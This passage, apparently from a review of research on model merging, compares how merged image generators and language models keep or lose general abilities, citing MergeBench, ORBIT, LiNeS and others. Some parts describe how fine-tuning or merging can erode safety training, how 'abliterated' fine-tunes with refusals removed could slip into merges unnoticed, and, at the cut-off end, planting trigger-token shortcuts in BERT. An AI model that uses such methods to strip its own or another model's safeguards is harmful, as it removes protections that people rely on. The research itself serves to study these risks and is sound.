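Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, measured whether a generator's safety training survives when a user adds a new style. They trained a safety adapter that stops Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing nudity, then added one of three anime-like styles. In the usual procedure, they trained the style adapter on top of the safety adapter. In the merge, they trained the style adapter on the original model and added both adapters at full strength. They tried two methods of safety training, ESD and SDD, and report the percentage of images with exposed body parts, averaged over the three styles:

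| Safety method | Safety adapter alone | Style trained on top | Adapters trained separately and merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| SDD | 3.7 | 29.1 | 1.8 |

The original model produced such images 56.5% of the time. None of the style datasets contained overt nudity, yet training on them undid much of the safety training, and merging prevented most of that loss. The styles may account for part of the low rates, since adding them to the unprotected model also reduced exposed body parts, to 50.8% on average. The merge did less well on a broader set of harmful prompts. The share of inappropriate images was 41.4% with the ESD safety adapter alone, 48.7% after merging and 66.6% after training the style on top.

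This is one of the few direct comparisons between merging and further gradient training, and merging did better. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because a style adapter trained on top of the safety adapter learned to counteract it. When they subtracted that style adapter, the model produced less nudity, even when the prompt asked for it. A user who merges a public style adapter may therefore weaken safety, depending on which model the adapter was trained on.

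Kim and colleagues deliberately included a safety adapter and gave it full strength, so their result does not show that safety filtering survives when nobody plans for it. They did not test an equal average, which would halve the adapter's effect on the weights.

### Measured abilities and visual impressions

Researchers usually test a merged classifier's untargeted abilities by measuring its accuracy on additional datasets. This gives clear numbers for forgotten classes and unfamiliar kinds of image, but it does not measure calibration, and an average over a thousand classes can hide the loss of a few.

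For generators, the studies most often measure general prompt following. Image quality is easy to measure, but the studies don't always measure it on the merged model. Kim and colleagues' main quality scores compare safety methods before any style is added. Their test of merged adapters measures how well the model learned a new subject, and the merge did as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The search experiment with English and Japanese image generators provides only a few samples as evidence of English image quality.

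TIFA, Image Reward and CLIP score all rate one image at a time, so they can miss a loss of variety. A generator that has lost one of two styles can still produce attractive images that match their prompts. FID compares whole collections of images and could detect such a loss, but Biggs and colleagues do not report it for their merged models. They also rely on example images as evidence of the specialists' particular strengths, such as better fingers from the model trained on body parts. A merge could lose that improvement while all three of its average scores rose.

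## Benchmarks that test merged language models on abilities outside the merge

Evaluations of merged language models mostly test the skills the developers wanted to combine. MergeBench, by He and colleagues, also measures how much of the base model's general knowledge the merged model keeps. Some of the merges it tested lost almost none of it, while others lost a third.

### How MergeBench works

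He and colleagues started from two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion. They took a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version of each and fine-tuned these eight base models separately on five domains, which produced 40 specialists:

| Domain | Training examples | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 30,000 | IFEval |
| Mathematics | 591,000 | GSM8K, MATH |
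| Multilingual understanding | 6,000 | MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag in several languages |
| Coding | 110,000 | HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Safety | 348,000 | four tests of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |

They then merged each base's five specialists with eight methods. Six are linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE, Fisher merging and RegMean. The seventh, Consensus TA, keeps only the weight changes that matter to at least two specialists. The eighth, Localize-and-Stitch, tries to identify the weights that carry each specialist's skill and copies only those into the base. One version selects them by training a mask on examples, and a "dataless" version selects the weights that changed most.

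A merge's score on each of the five target skills is a percentage of the matching specialist's score in that domain. Its general abilities are compared with the base model's on six tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), TriviaQA (factual knowledge), SQuADv2 and CoQA (questions about a given text), PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and French-to-English translation.

Two of these six tests partly overlap with the merge. Several methods need validation data to tune their settings, and He and colleagues used MMLU's science and mathematics questions as the validation set for mathematics. Translation is close to what the multilingual specialist learned. Both overlaps could make retention look somewhat better than it would on unrelated abilities.

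### Retention on the eight base models

These are mean scores in per cent over all the merging methods, counting the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch separately:

| Base model | Target skills, relative to specialists | General tests, relative to base | Lowest and highest on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, pretrained | 70.8 | 96.9 | 91.0–99.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 89.2 | 101.7 | 100.3–102.7 |
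| Llama-3.2-3B, pretrained | 69.2 | 93.5 | 84.9–97.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 95.1 | 92.2 | 89.3–93.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained | 90.2 | 74.7 | 59.7–81.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 99.3 | 90.0 | 70.3–101.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 83.6 | 74.7 | 68.5–80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.9 | 86.4 | 71.9–94.4 |

He and colleagues conclude that merging works better on stronger base models, meaning larger or instruction-tuned ones. That is true of the target skills, but on the general tests, merges of the two large pretrained models lost a quarter of the base's score, while merges of the two small ones lost 3% and 6.5%. A developer who looked only at the target scores would have preferred the merges that lost the most on the general tests.

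Model size may not be the cause. He and colleagues trained the 8B and 9B specialists at five times the learning rate they used for the smaller models, and added a stage of reinforcement learning for the large mathematics specialists. Both changes probably moved the weights further from the base, which should cause more forgetting if the drift argument is right. Separating the two explanations would require training models of every size the same way.

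The large instruction-tuned models lost only 10% and 14%, despite having the same high learning rate. He et al. suggest that specialists built on an instruction-tuned base diverge less because they share a longer period of training. They use this to explain the better target scores, but smaller changes would also protect general knowledge.

The last column shows how much the merging method can matter. Fisher merging combined five instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B specialists into a model that retained 70.3% of the base model's general score. Consensus TA combined the same five into a model that retained 101.3% and was also better at the target skills.

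These scores cover the merged models but not the individual specialists, so they don't show whether the losses came from fine-tuning or from merging. A merged model that retains 75% may have lost most of the rest during fine-tuning, and merging may even have reversed part of that loss. Each score is also an average of six tests, which could hide a severe loss on one of them.

### Small coefficients and selective sparsity

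He and colleagues attribute good retention to two features of merging methods: small scaling factors, which keep the merged model near its base, and sparsity, which leaves many weights unchanged. The averages over all eight base models give mixed support:

| Method | Target skills (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TIES | 84.8 | 91.7 |
| Linear averaging | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| Consensus TA | 87.6 | 89.8 |
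| Localize-and-Stitch, dataless | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, trained mask | 89.7 | 87.8 |
| RegMean | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| DARE | 83.1 | 87.1 |
| Fisher merging | 83.0 | 85.7 |

The best evidence on scaling comes from comparing linear averaging with task arithmetic, which differ only in the factor λ. Averaging five parents fixes λ at 0.2, while He and colleagues tuned it between 0.1 and 1 for task arithmetic. They report that the tuned value was typically above 0.2. On the four pretrained bases, task arithmetic scored 6.3 points higher than averaging on the target skills but 7.6 points lower on the general tests, the trade-off they describe.

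On the four instruction-tuned bases, task arithmetic scored about two points higher on both. This may be because tuning set the coefficient to 0.1 for some of these models, which would put them closer to the base than averaging would. If so, a small coefficient helped there too, without lowering scores on the target skills.

The evidence for sparsity is weaker. TIES beat plain averaging on the general tests by only 0.7 points, and most of that gain came from the two large pretrained bases. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it did 1.7 points worse than averaging. TIES also required a search over 30 combinations of settings, while averaging required none. He et al. describe the trained mask of Localize-and-Stitch as particularly effective against forgetting, but the method retained less than plain averaging and less than a point more than DARE.

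How a method chooses which changes to drop seems to matter more than whether it drops any. TIES retained more than DARE on seven of the eight bases and matched it on the other. TIES drops only the smallest changes, whereas DARE drops changes at random and rescales the rest, which adds drift.

### The comparison with multi-task training

He et al. also trained multi-task models on the data from all five domains together. These models had their clearest advantage over the merged models on the target skills when the domains did not conflict and the data were well balanced. The merged models retained more of their performance on the general tests.

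Even TIES, which had the best average retention of the merging methods, lost 19% of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B's general score and 18% of Gemma-2-9B's. That loss would matter to someone choosing between a merge and the untouched base model, regardless of how the multi-task model performed.

The comparison also favours merging because most of the merges scale down their parents' changes, while the multi-task model kept its changes at full strength. He and colleagues chose the scale by testing several values. This advantage has little to do with combining specialists, since a developer could also scale down the multi-task model's changes by mixing it with its base. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, joint training followed by such mixing did better than averaging separate specialists. A scaled-down multi-task model would therefore be a better control.

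Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, tested the underlying assumption that a merge protects general abilities because it is restricted to combinations of task vectors. They merged Qwen3 specialists in medical diagnosis, sorting of banking queries, instruction following and judging the usefulness of answers. They used a small held-out part of the training data in two ways. In one, they searched for the best merging coefficients. In the other, they took a merged model with default coefficients and trained it by gradient descent, using a LoRA adapter. No specialist had trained for mathematics (GSM8K) or programming (MBPP), so these served as the control tasks. These are mean accuracies in per cent:

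| Model | Control task | Tuned coefficients | Gradient training from a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 40.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP | 30.7 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 64.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MBPP | 41.7 | 49.8 |

Gradient training did better in three of the four comparisons, and on the larger model it restored both control tasks to about their original level. Tuning coefficients produced the worst result, a score of 21.7 on MBPP for a task-arithmetic merge of Qwen3-1.7B, while gradient training that started from a task-arithmetic merge reached 50.0. Yang and colleagues conclude that gradient training did not systematically cause more forgetting.

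Their result doesn't directly contradict MergeBench, because they trained an existing merge briefly on little data, whereas He and colleagues' multi-task models learned all five domains from the full datasets. But it weakens the explanation that merging protects general abilities by restricting the values the weights can take. A search over coefficients can choose values that damage an unscored ability, and it can't repair that damage with changes outside the space of task vectors.

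### What multiple-choice tests can miss

The choice of general tests can hide severe damage. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B, an instruction-tuned model, on questions and answers from recent biomedical articles. The model's accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its answer, fell from 71% to 9%, but its MMLU score barely changed. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the available options, so the model never had to write an answer.

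Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *HyperRepair*. They fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to classify voice-assistant commands and tested it on 15 general benchmarks. Its mean score fell from 65.8 to 57.6 on the 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and from 53.1 to 0.6 on the three that require it to write mathematics or code.

Neither experiment involved merging, but both concern the kind of specialist model that people merge. This problem affects MergeBench less than it would affect a test of MMLU alone, because MergeBench's translation tests and some of its question-answering tests require the model to generate text. MergeBench still doesn't test instruction following as an untargeted ability, because one of its five specialists was trained to follow instructions.

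### Merging an audio specialist back into its base

When a fine-tuned model has lost general abilities, a developer can try to recover them by merging it with its base model, as in the WiSE-FT experiments on image classifiers. Crisostomi describes this as common practice, but says researchers have studied it less systematically than other uses of merging. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that such merging failed to reduce forgetting in some released models.

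Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) report a successful case in *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*. They studied NatureLM-audio, a model that identifies animals from recordings. Its developers built it by training a LoRA adapter on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for about two million steps. The model was right 60–80% of the time when asked for only a species' common name or only its scientific name, but accuracy fell to 6% on recordings of marine mammals and 12% on birds when a prompt asked for both. It often gave only one of the names or started describing the animal's behaviour.

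Because the specialist is a LoRA adapter on an unchanged base, averaging the two is equivalent to scaling the adapter by a fraction α, the specialist's mixing weight. At α ≈ 0.7, accuracy on the combined prompt rose to 45% for marine mammals and 63% for birds. The specialist had retained the knowledge of both names but lost the ability to give them together. Below 0.5, accuracy on the combined prompt fell sharply again because the model no longer recognised the species well enough.

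Lowering α brought this recovery but steadily reduced accuracy on the single-name prompts, which resemble the specialist's training data. Marincione and colleagues describe the loss as minimal but show it only in graphs. Anyone who needs just one name per recording is better off with the original specialist.

They also tested 425 recordings of animals from families that the specialist had not trained on, with 40 possible species listed in the prompt. The merged model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the specialist. A simpler test with two species showed that the improvement came from fewer invalid answers. The specialist seldom confused the two species, but it often named one that was not on the list. These answers disappeared as α fell, and the best α was about 0.4.

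The best mixing weight therefore depended on the task. A weight of 0.7 worked best for the combined prompt and 0.4 for the short list, where recognising the species was easier. Marincione and colleagues recommend values between 0.4 and 0.6. The study tests instruction following only on prompts about animal sounds, so it does not show how much of Llama's conversational ability or general knowledge returned. Adding labelled example recordings to the prompt gave no consistent benefit at any α, though neither the specialist nor its base had trained on prompts with several recordings.

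### ORBIT: averaging with the base during training

Merging a fine-tuned model back with the original can come too late to restore lost abilities. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma3-1B for generative retrieval, in which a language model recommends products by generating their identification codes. Each product had a code of four new tokens, and the model learned to predict the next product from a customer's earlier reviews. Its mean score on eight text benchmarks fell from 35.7 to about 15.5, which is roughly the score from guessing, since some of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps.

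Verma and colleagues averaged the finished model with its base, using a range of mixing weights, but none gave both good text scores and good recommendations. They suggest that too much forgetting had already occurred for averaging to help.

Their method, ORBIT, averages during training instead. After each step, the program counts how many weights have changed sign since training began. If the share exceeds a limit, usually 0.7%, it replaces the current weights with the midpoint between them and the original ones:

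θ ← (θ + θ₀) / 2

Training continues from there. The program does not average the weights for the new product tokens because they have no useful original values. This procedure requires gradient-based training, and someone who downloads a finished specialist can't use it.

These results use the 0.7% limit. Recall is the percentage of cases in which the correct product was among the model's first ten recommendations:

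| Model and products | Text score: base | Text score: ordinary fine-tuning | Text score: ORBIT | Recall: ordinary fine-tuning | Recall: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, sports | 35.7 | 15.5 | 28.9 | 3.76 | 2.42 |
| 1B, toys | 35.7 | 15.6 | 31.0 | 6.57 | 4.40 |
| 1B, beauty | 35.7 | 15.7 | 30.5 | 6.06 | 3.90 |
| 4B, sports | 57.0 | 15.6 | 47.9 | 3.63 | 2.58 |

On sports products, the 1B model retained 81% of the base's text score. This overstates how much it kept, because a model that had lost everything would still score 43% of the base. Measured from that 43% baseline, ORBIT prevented 66% of the loss with the 1B model and 78% with the larger model. It also gave up 29–36% of the specialist's recall.

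Part of ORBIT's benefit may come from its lower learning rate, which was a constant 0.001, compared with a peak of 0.02 in ordinary fine-tuning. The higher rate may also help explain why averaging at the end failed. Soup-to-Go, an earlier method that averages with the base model at fixed intervals, is a fairer comparison because Verma and colleagues ran it at ORBIT's learning rate. With averaging every 2,000 steps, Soup-to-Go did worse than ORBIT on both measures for toys and beauty products. On sports products, it had a higher text score but lower recall. For the 4B model, the two methods were almost equal, at 48.1 and 47.9 on text and 2.54 and 2.58 on recall. Repeated averaging seems to matter more than how ORBIT schedules it.

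The limit sets the trade-off between text ability and recall. When Verma and colleagues limited the ordinary distance between the weights instead of sign changes, a limit of 50 preserved the whole text score but only a third of the recall. A limit of 500 preserved much more recall but lost almost all the text ability. They also used both text and recommendation scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the text abilities were partly targets. A developer without such tests might have picked a worse version.

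### LiNeS: different scaling for each layer

The methods so far scale every layer's changes equally. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, scale them by depth, on the theory that early layers hold general features and later ones hold task-specific features. In a network with L layers, the changes in layer ℓ are multiplied by:

λ(ℓ) = γ + (1 − γ) · (ℓ − 1) / (L − 1)

With γ = 0.2 and 12 layers, the first layer keeps 20% of its changes, the sixth 56% and the last all of them.

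Wang and colleagues tested this on the image model CLIP ViT-B/32. They fine-tuned a copy on each of eight classification tasks and used the other seven as control tasks:

| Model | Fine-tuned task (%) | Control tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then scaled with LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |

The method recovered 10.0 of the 10.3 points lost and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned task by 0.2 points. When Wang and colleagues scaled down the later layers instead, accuracy on the fine-tuned task dropped sharply and the control tasks recovered less. The direction of the scaling therefore matters, as their theory predicts.

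This recovery takes the least effort of the three, but the control tasks were not strictly untargeted, because Wang and colleagues chose γ for each model to balance accuracy on the fine-tuned task against accuracy on the control tasks. Tuning a single setting leaves little room for overfitting, but someone who scored only the fine-tuned task would have no reason to choose a low γ.

Wang and colleagues tested LiNeS on language models only for skills the merges targeted, so their experiments don't show whether its scaling by layer also restores abilities a language model has forgotten. When they applied LiNeS to task-arithmetic merges of several T5-large specialists, the mean score on seven language tasks rose from 71.9 to 76.4. LiNeS also improved merges of two Llama 2 7B models that had been trained to write better summaries under different reward scores.

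### Correcting only the prompts that need it

Merging a specialist back into its base model produces a single set of weights for every prompt, so scaling down the specialist's changes also affects its performance in its own domain. Tang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the specialist's weights unchanged and adding a small side network, with about 0.13% as many parameters as the model. A gate applies the side network's correction to general prompts but not to those from the specialist's domain. A second network generates the correction for each new specialist, based on how the specialist's internal activity differs from the base model's.

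Tang and colleagues tested three specialists built on Qwen2.5-7B. The base model averaged 63.3 on the 15 general benchmarks, and the specialists averaged 54.0. The correction raised the specialists to 61.2, compared with 57.0 for a method that prunes harmful weight changes. Across these specialists and three built on Llama, the corrected models kept 99.5% of their domain scores. When the correction was left on for every prompt, general scores rose further but domain scores fell, which supports the researchers' view that a single correction for all prompts forces a trade-off.

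Some of the gain is probably new learning rather than recovery. Tang and colleagues trained the corrections on labelled examples of general tasks, and one corrected specialist scored 65.4 on a benchmark where the base model scored 51.4. Because this training explicitly targeted general abilities, the method may do less for abilities that the examples do not cover.

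## Comparisons of publicly released models before and after merging

Many people who merge models download fine-tuned models published by others and have no say in how they were made. Two papers have tested merges of such models on broad sets of questions. In the first, mixing a fine-tuned model with its base helped in one case and severely damaged the model in another. In the second, merging mostly preserved general scores, but many of the merged models hardly differed from the base model.

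### Why an average can hide forgetting

A benchmark score is an average, so it stays the same if a model loses some correct answers and gains the same number of others. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before a merge. After the merge, it gets 15 of those wrong but correctly answers 15 that it previously got wrong. Its score is still 60 and its retention is 100%, even though it now fails a quarter of the questions it used to answer correctly.

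In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that such losses matter because facts are not interchangeable. Knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare models question by question, counting answers that went from right to wrong (forgetting) separately from those that went from wrong to right. They divide both counts by the total number of questions, so each is 15% in the example. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach but divides the losses by the number of questions the model first got right, which gives 25%. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two counts:

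change in accuracy = 100 · (gained − lost) / number of questions

Many of a model's answers also change during ordinary training. According to *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model solved up to 25% of a benchmark's questions at some checkpoint but got them wrong at the end of training.

A model can also lose other abilities while its scores on popular benchmarks stay stable. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further on legal data. Its scores for academic knowledge and instruction following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, while its score for handling several languages fell by 16.4%.

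### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some answers change from right to wrong only because a lucky guess did not repeat. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. If accuracy before the change is a, the share of all questions that the model got right by luck is therefore (1 − a)/(k − 1). They multiply this share by the error rate afterwards, 1 − b, to estimate how many lucky answers turned wrong, and subtract the result from the raw forgetting F:

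adjusted forgetting = F − (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

They set negative results to zero and subtract the same amount from the gains.

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right, raw forgetting is 10 points. The share of lucky answers before the drop was 0.2/3, or 6.7%, and multiplying it by the later error rate of 30% gives 2 points. Adjusted forgetting is therefore 8 points by Harmon and colleagues' formula, although they report about 6 in both the original paper and the 2026 conference version.

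The correction is probably too small. Suppose a model takes this test twice with no change in its knowledge and scores 80% each time. If it makes new guesses the second time, it gets three-quarters of its earlier correct guesses wrong, which is 5% of all questions. The formula uses the model's overall error rate of 20%, although the model fails far more often on questions it has to guess, so the correction removes only 1.3 points and leaves 3.7% of questions wrongly counted as forgotten.

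Real models do not guess entirely afresh, so the error is probably smaller in practice. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2, and by their measure it lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. Weaker models guess more often, so small losses in a 7-billion-parameter model may be mostly noise.

Models may also favour one option when they guess. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) uses a related correction on yes-or-no questions about images and checks for this bias. The models answered "yes" between 44% and 49% of the time in every reported run, so the bias had little effect on its results.

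The same assumption gives an estimate of how many answers a model knows:

known share = (k · a − 1) / (k − 1)

In the four-option example, the known share falls 13.3 points, from 73.3% to 60%. The drop in raw accuracy is smaller because random guessing still gets a quarter of the forgotten answers right.

A model may also appear to have forgotten an answer because it fails to give it in the required format. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that embedded their answers in Python code, and others that replied with a number when the test asked for a letter.

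### Mixing three fine-tuned models with their bases

Harmon and colleagues used this measure to test whether merging a fine-tuned model with its base restores what fine-tuning lost. They chose three public 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the pretrained Qwen2.5, with extensive further training on code. OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 start from the instruction-tuned version, with further training on examples of step-by-step reasoning.

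For the two OpenThinker models, they made linear averages with a mixing weight of 20% or 80% for the base and tested them on MMLU. These are known shares in per cent, taken from the paper's appendix:

| Fine-tuned model | Weight of base in merge | Base | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker | 20% | 66.1 | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| OpenThinker | 80% | 66.1 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| OpenThinker3 | 20% | 67.8 | 66.7 | 24.9 |
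| OpenThinker3 | 80% | 63.8 | 63.8 | 31.7 |

The scores of the unmerged models differ between the two OpenThinker3 rows, presumably because the comparisons covered different sets of questions.

Merging worked fairly well for OpenThinker. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the merge with 80% of the base lost 6.6% of answers and gained 12.1%. Harmon and colleagues write that merging did not reduce forgetting in their experiments, but their tables suggest it did here. On humanities and social science questions, OpenThinker forgot 15.8% relative to its base, while the merges forgot only 9.4% and 3.7%. The merge with 80% of the base also kept most of OpenThinker's advantage on MMLU's mathematics questions: its known share was 70.1%, against 72.1% for OpenThinker and 65.3% for the base. The results do not cover harder mathematics, where a loss of reasoning skill would be easier to see.

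OpenThinker3 did far worse, with both merges losing at least half of the knowledge measured in either parent. Harmon and colleagues read the outputs and found that the merged models often repeated words or phrases and usually did not reach an answer. The scores therefore reflect a general breakdown and are weak evidence of which facts survived in the weights.

The Qwen2.5-Coder merges were less extreme. Harmon and colleagues conclude that even small mixes with the base harmed this model, but the net loss depends on the merging rule. Relative to the coding model, the results across all benchmarks were:

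| Merge | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Linear, 0.8 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| SLERP, 0.2 | 13.4 | 9.3 |
| SLERP, 0.8 | 15.3 | 7.5 |

The merge in the top row lost 17.1% of answers in mathematics and gained only 7.7%, while in general knowledge it lost 6.5% and gained 15.6%. Its gains slightly outnumber its losses overall, so a comparison of averages would have shown no harm.

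It is unclear which models these figures compare. In the table that should compare the merges with Qwen2.5, seven of the eight reference scores are identical to those listed elsewhere in the appendix for Qwen2.5-Coder. In the table that should use Qwen2.5-Coder, seven of the eight match the scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct. Harmon and colleagues may have mislabelled the reference models or merged a different pair, so the OpenThinker results are safer to rely on.

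### Too few checkpoints or too much drift

These failures surprised Harmon and colleagues. One of their two explanations is that they merged only two checkpoints at a time, while earlier work often merged eight or more. This is not very convincing, because merging more models helps mainly by keeping the result close to the base model, and giving the base a mixing weight of 80% does the same. Merging two models was also enough in the experiments with CLIP and with the model that identifies animals from recordings.

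Their other explanation is that these models had drifted unusually far from their bases. This is plausible for Qwen2.5-Coder, since continued pretraining usually changes weights much more than supervised fine-tuning. The gap between SLERP and linear averaging also fits this explanation, because the two methods give nearly the same result when the parents' weights point in similar directions. Verma and colleagues saw a similar failure when they averaged a model with its base after fine-tuning had destroyed most of the model's text ability.

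The merge of OpenThinker3 with 80% of the base lost half of its known answers, and distance from the base cannot by itself explain this loss. The merge contains only a fifth of the fine-tuning changes, so its squared drift is 4% of OpenThinker3's. The quadratic formula therefore predicts that it would lose much less than OpenThinker3, which itself lost little on MMLU. The result looks like an error barrier, which large drift could produce by moving a model into a different basin, but a fault in the merging or prompting could produce the same symptoms.

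These three cases are enough to support the paper's conclusion that merging does not *reliably* reduce forgetting, but too few to show how often it fails, especially since all three models are the same size and descend from Qwen2.5.

### Merging unrelated public fine-tunes

In a larger experiment, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested whether merging many unrelated fine-tunes can improve a model's general abilities. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* started from four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. For each, they downloaded twelve public fine-tunes, including models for home automation, finance, Italian and theorem proving. They merged 15 random groups at each size of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tunes, and then merged all twelve. They tested every merge on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reasoning.

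They compared six methods, four of which are new here:

- Model Stock averages the fine-tunes, then moves the result back towards the base. It moves further back when the fine-tunes' changes point in different directions.
- TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions of change from each fine-tune and adjusts them so that they do not overlap.
- Iso-C gives every direction in the combined change equal strength.
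- Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions and works on top of another method.

The table shows the mean difference from the base model's accuracy, in percentage points, across the four base models:

| Method | 2 fine-tunes | 6 fine-tunes | 12 fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
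| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

The individual fine-tunes scored 1.11 points below their base models on average, and only a quarter beat them. Every task-arithmetic merge of six or more fine-tunes beat its base, though on three of the four base models the mean gain never reached one point. The 15 groups of each size are not independent tests, because any two groups of ten drawn from twelve fine-tunes share at least eight. Hitit and colleagues report overall accuracy, not which answers changed, so a one-point gain could mean that a merged model answered 11% of questions newly right and 10% newly wrong.

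They also conclude that task arithmetic usually beats the best individual fine-tune, but the table behind this claim shows between 17% and 75% of the individual fine-tunes for each base model beating the one labelled best, which is impossible. The comparison with the base models is more trustworthy.

### Why staying near the base looks like preservation

Several of these methods barely change the base model, so they keep nearly all of its general ability but take little from the fine-tunes. The "task arithmetic" used by Hitit and colleagues is linear averaging, because their software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of fine-tunes. Those task vectors were nearly orthogonal, which makes their average much shorter than the individual vectors. For example, the average of twelve orthogonal task vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.29.

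Model Stock moves even less. If θ is the typical angle between the task vectors of n fine-tunes, the method keeps this fraction of the average change:

t = n cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) cos θ)

For twelve fine-tunes with a cosine similarity of 0.02, t is about 0.20. The average of their changes is 0.32 times as long as each individual change, and scaling it by t leaves the merge only 6% as far from the base as each fine-tune is. Its general scores can hardly fall, but it is unlikely to keep much of what the fine-tunes learned.

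TIES stayed close for a different reason, its small scaling factor. Hitit and colleagues set λ to 0.1 after finding that accuracy fell steadily as λ rose. They think the TIES rule for resolving sign conflicts removes the cancellation that makes plain averaging safe. They tuned λ on average accuracy across the same benchmarks, so the TIES merges were partly optimised for general abilities.

Iso-C and TSV-Merge moved several times as far from the base model as the other methods did, and Hitit and colleagues attribute the two methods' losses to that distance. Some of the distance may come from scaling rather than from how these methods treat directions. Iso-C makes all directions in an update equally strong, which cannot lengthen the update, so it could not have moved further than task arithmetic if both had started from the same average of the fine-tuning updates. Iso-C probably started from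 the sum, which for twelve fine-tunes is twelve times as long as the average. When Hitit and colleagues used the sum for task arithmetic, its accuracy also fell rapidly as the scaling factor λ rose. A smaller λ might therefore have made Iso-C look much better at preserving general ability.

Researchers would also have to test the parents' special skills to tell whether a merge preserved capabilities or barely changed the base model. The main experiment did not test these skills for most of the fine-tunes, so it could not have detected the kind of merging collapse that Cao and colleagues found in specialist skills. In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged three medical and three mathematics fine-tunes of each Qwen3 model. On medical and mathematics questions, most methods did about as well with all six as with only the three from the matching field. Hitit and colleagues take this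 as evidence that the merged model keeps both specialities. But two merges that had both stayed near the base would also have similar scores. Comparing the merges with the individual specialists would show whether the skills survived.

### What varies between public fine-tunes

Tests on public models are realistic because they include the poor fine-tunes and mismatched training that someone merging downloaded models will encounter. They can show that a method fails on such models, but rarely why. OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 merge differently, but they also differ in training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of drift. MergeBench used specialists trained for the study and generally found better retention, but public fine-tunes differ from those specialists in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap.

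The training data of public models may also be unknown. If a fine-tuned model was trained on questions from one of the 16 benchmarks, a merge that includes it could score higher because of memorised answers. Repeating the tests with newly written questions would help rule this out.

At least five of the 48 public fine-tunes that Hitit and colleagues used are "abliterated", meaning that someone edited them to remove their ability to refuse harmful requests, which a merge might be expected to keep. None of the 16 benchmarks measures refusals, so a merge that included one of these models could beat its base on general accuracy while refusing harmful requests less often.

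## Experiments that track one known behaviour through a merge

A benchmark score combines many abilities, and it is often unclear which parent each came from. Some researchers avoid this problem by following a single behaviour that they planted in the parents or measured in each of them before the merge. They find fairly consistently that a behaviour shared by all the parents usually survives averaging, while one that only a single parent has fades, often much faster than that parent's mixing weight would suggest.

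### Planted shortcuts, biases and memorised articles

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and taught each copy a different shortcut. They inserted special tokens into about a sixth of the training reviews and labelled those reviews according to a rule. Under one rule, a review was negative if token A came before token B and positive if B came first. They trained each copy until it followed its rule in more than 95% of test cases.

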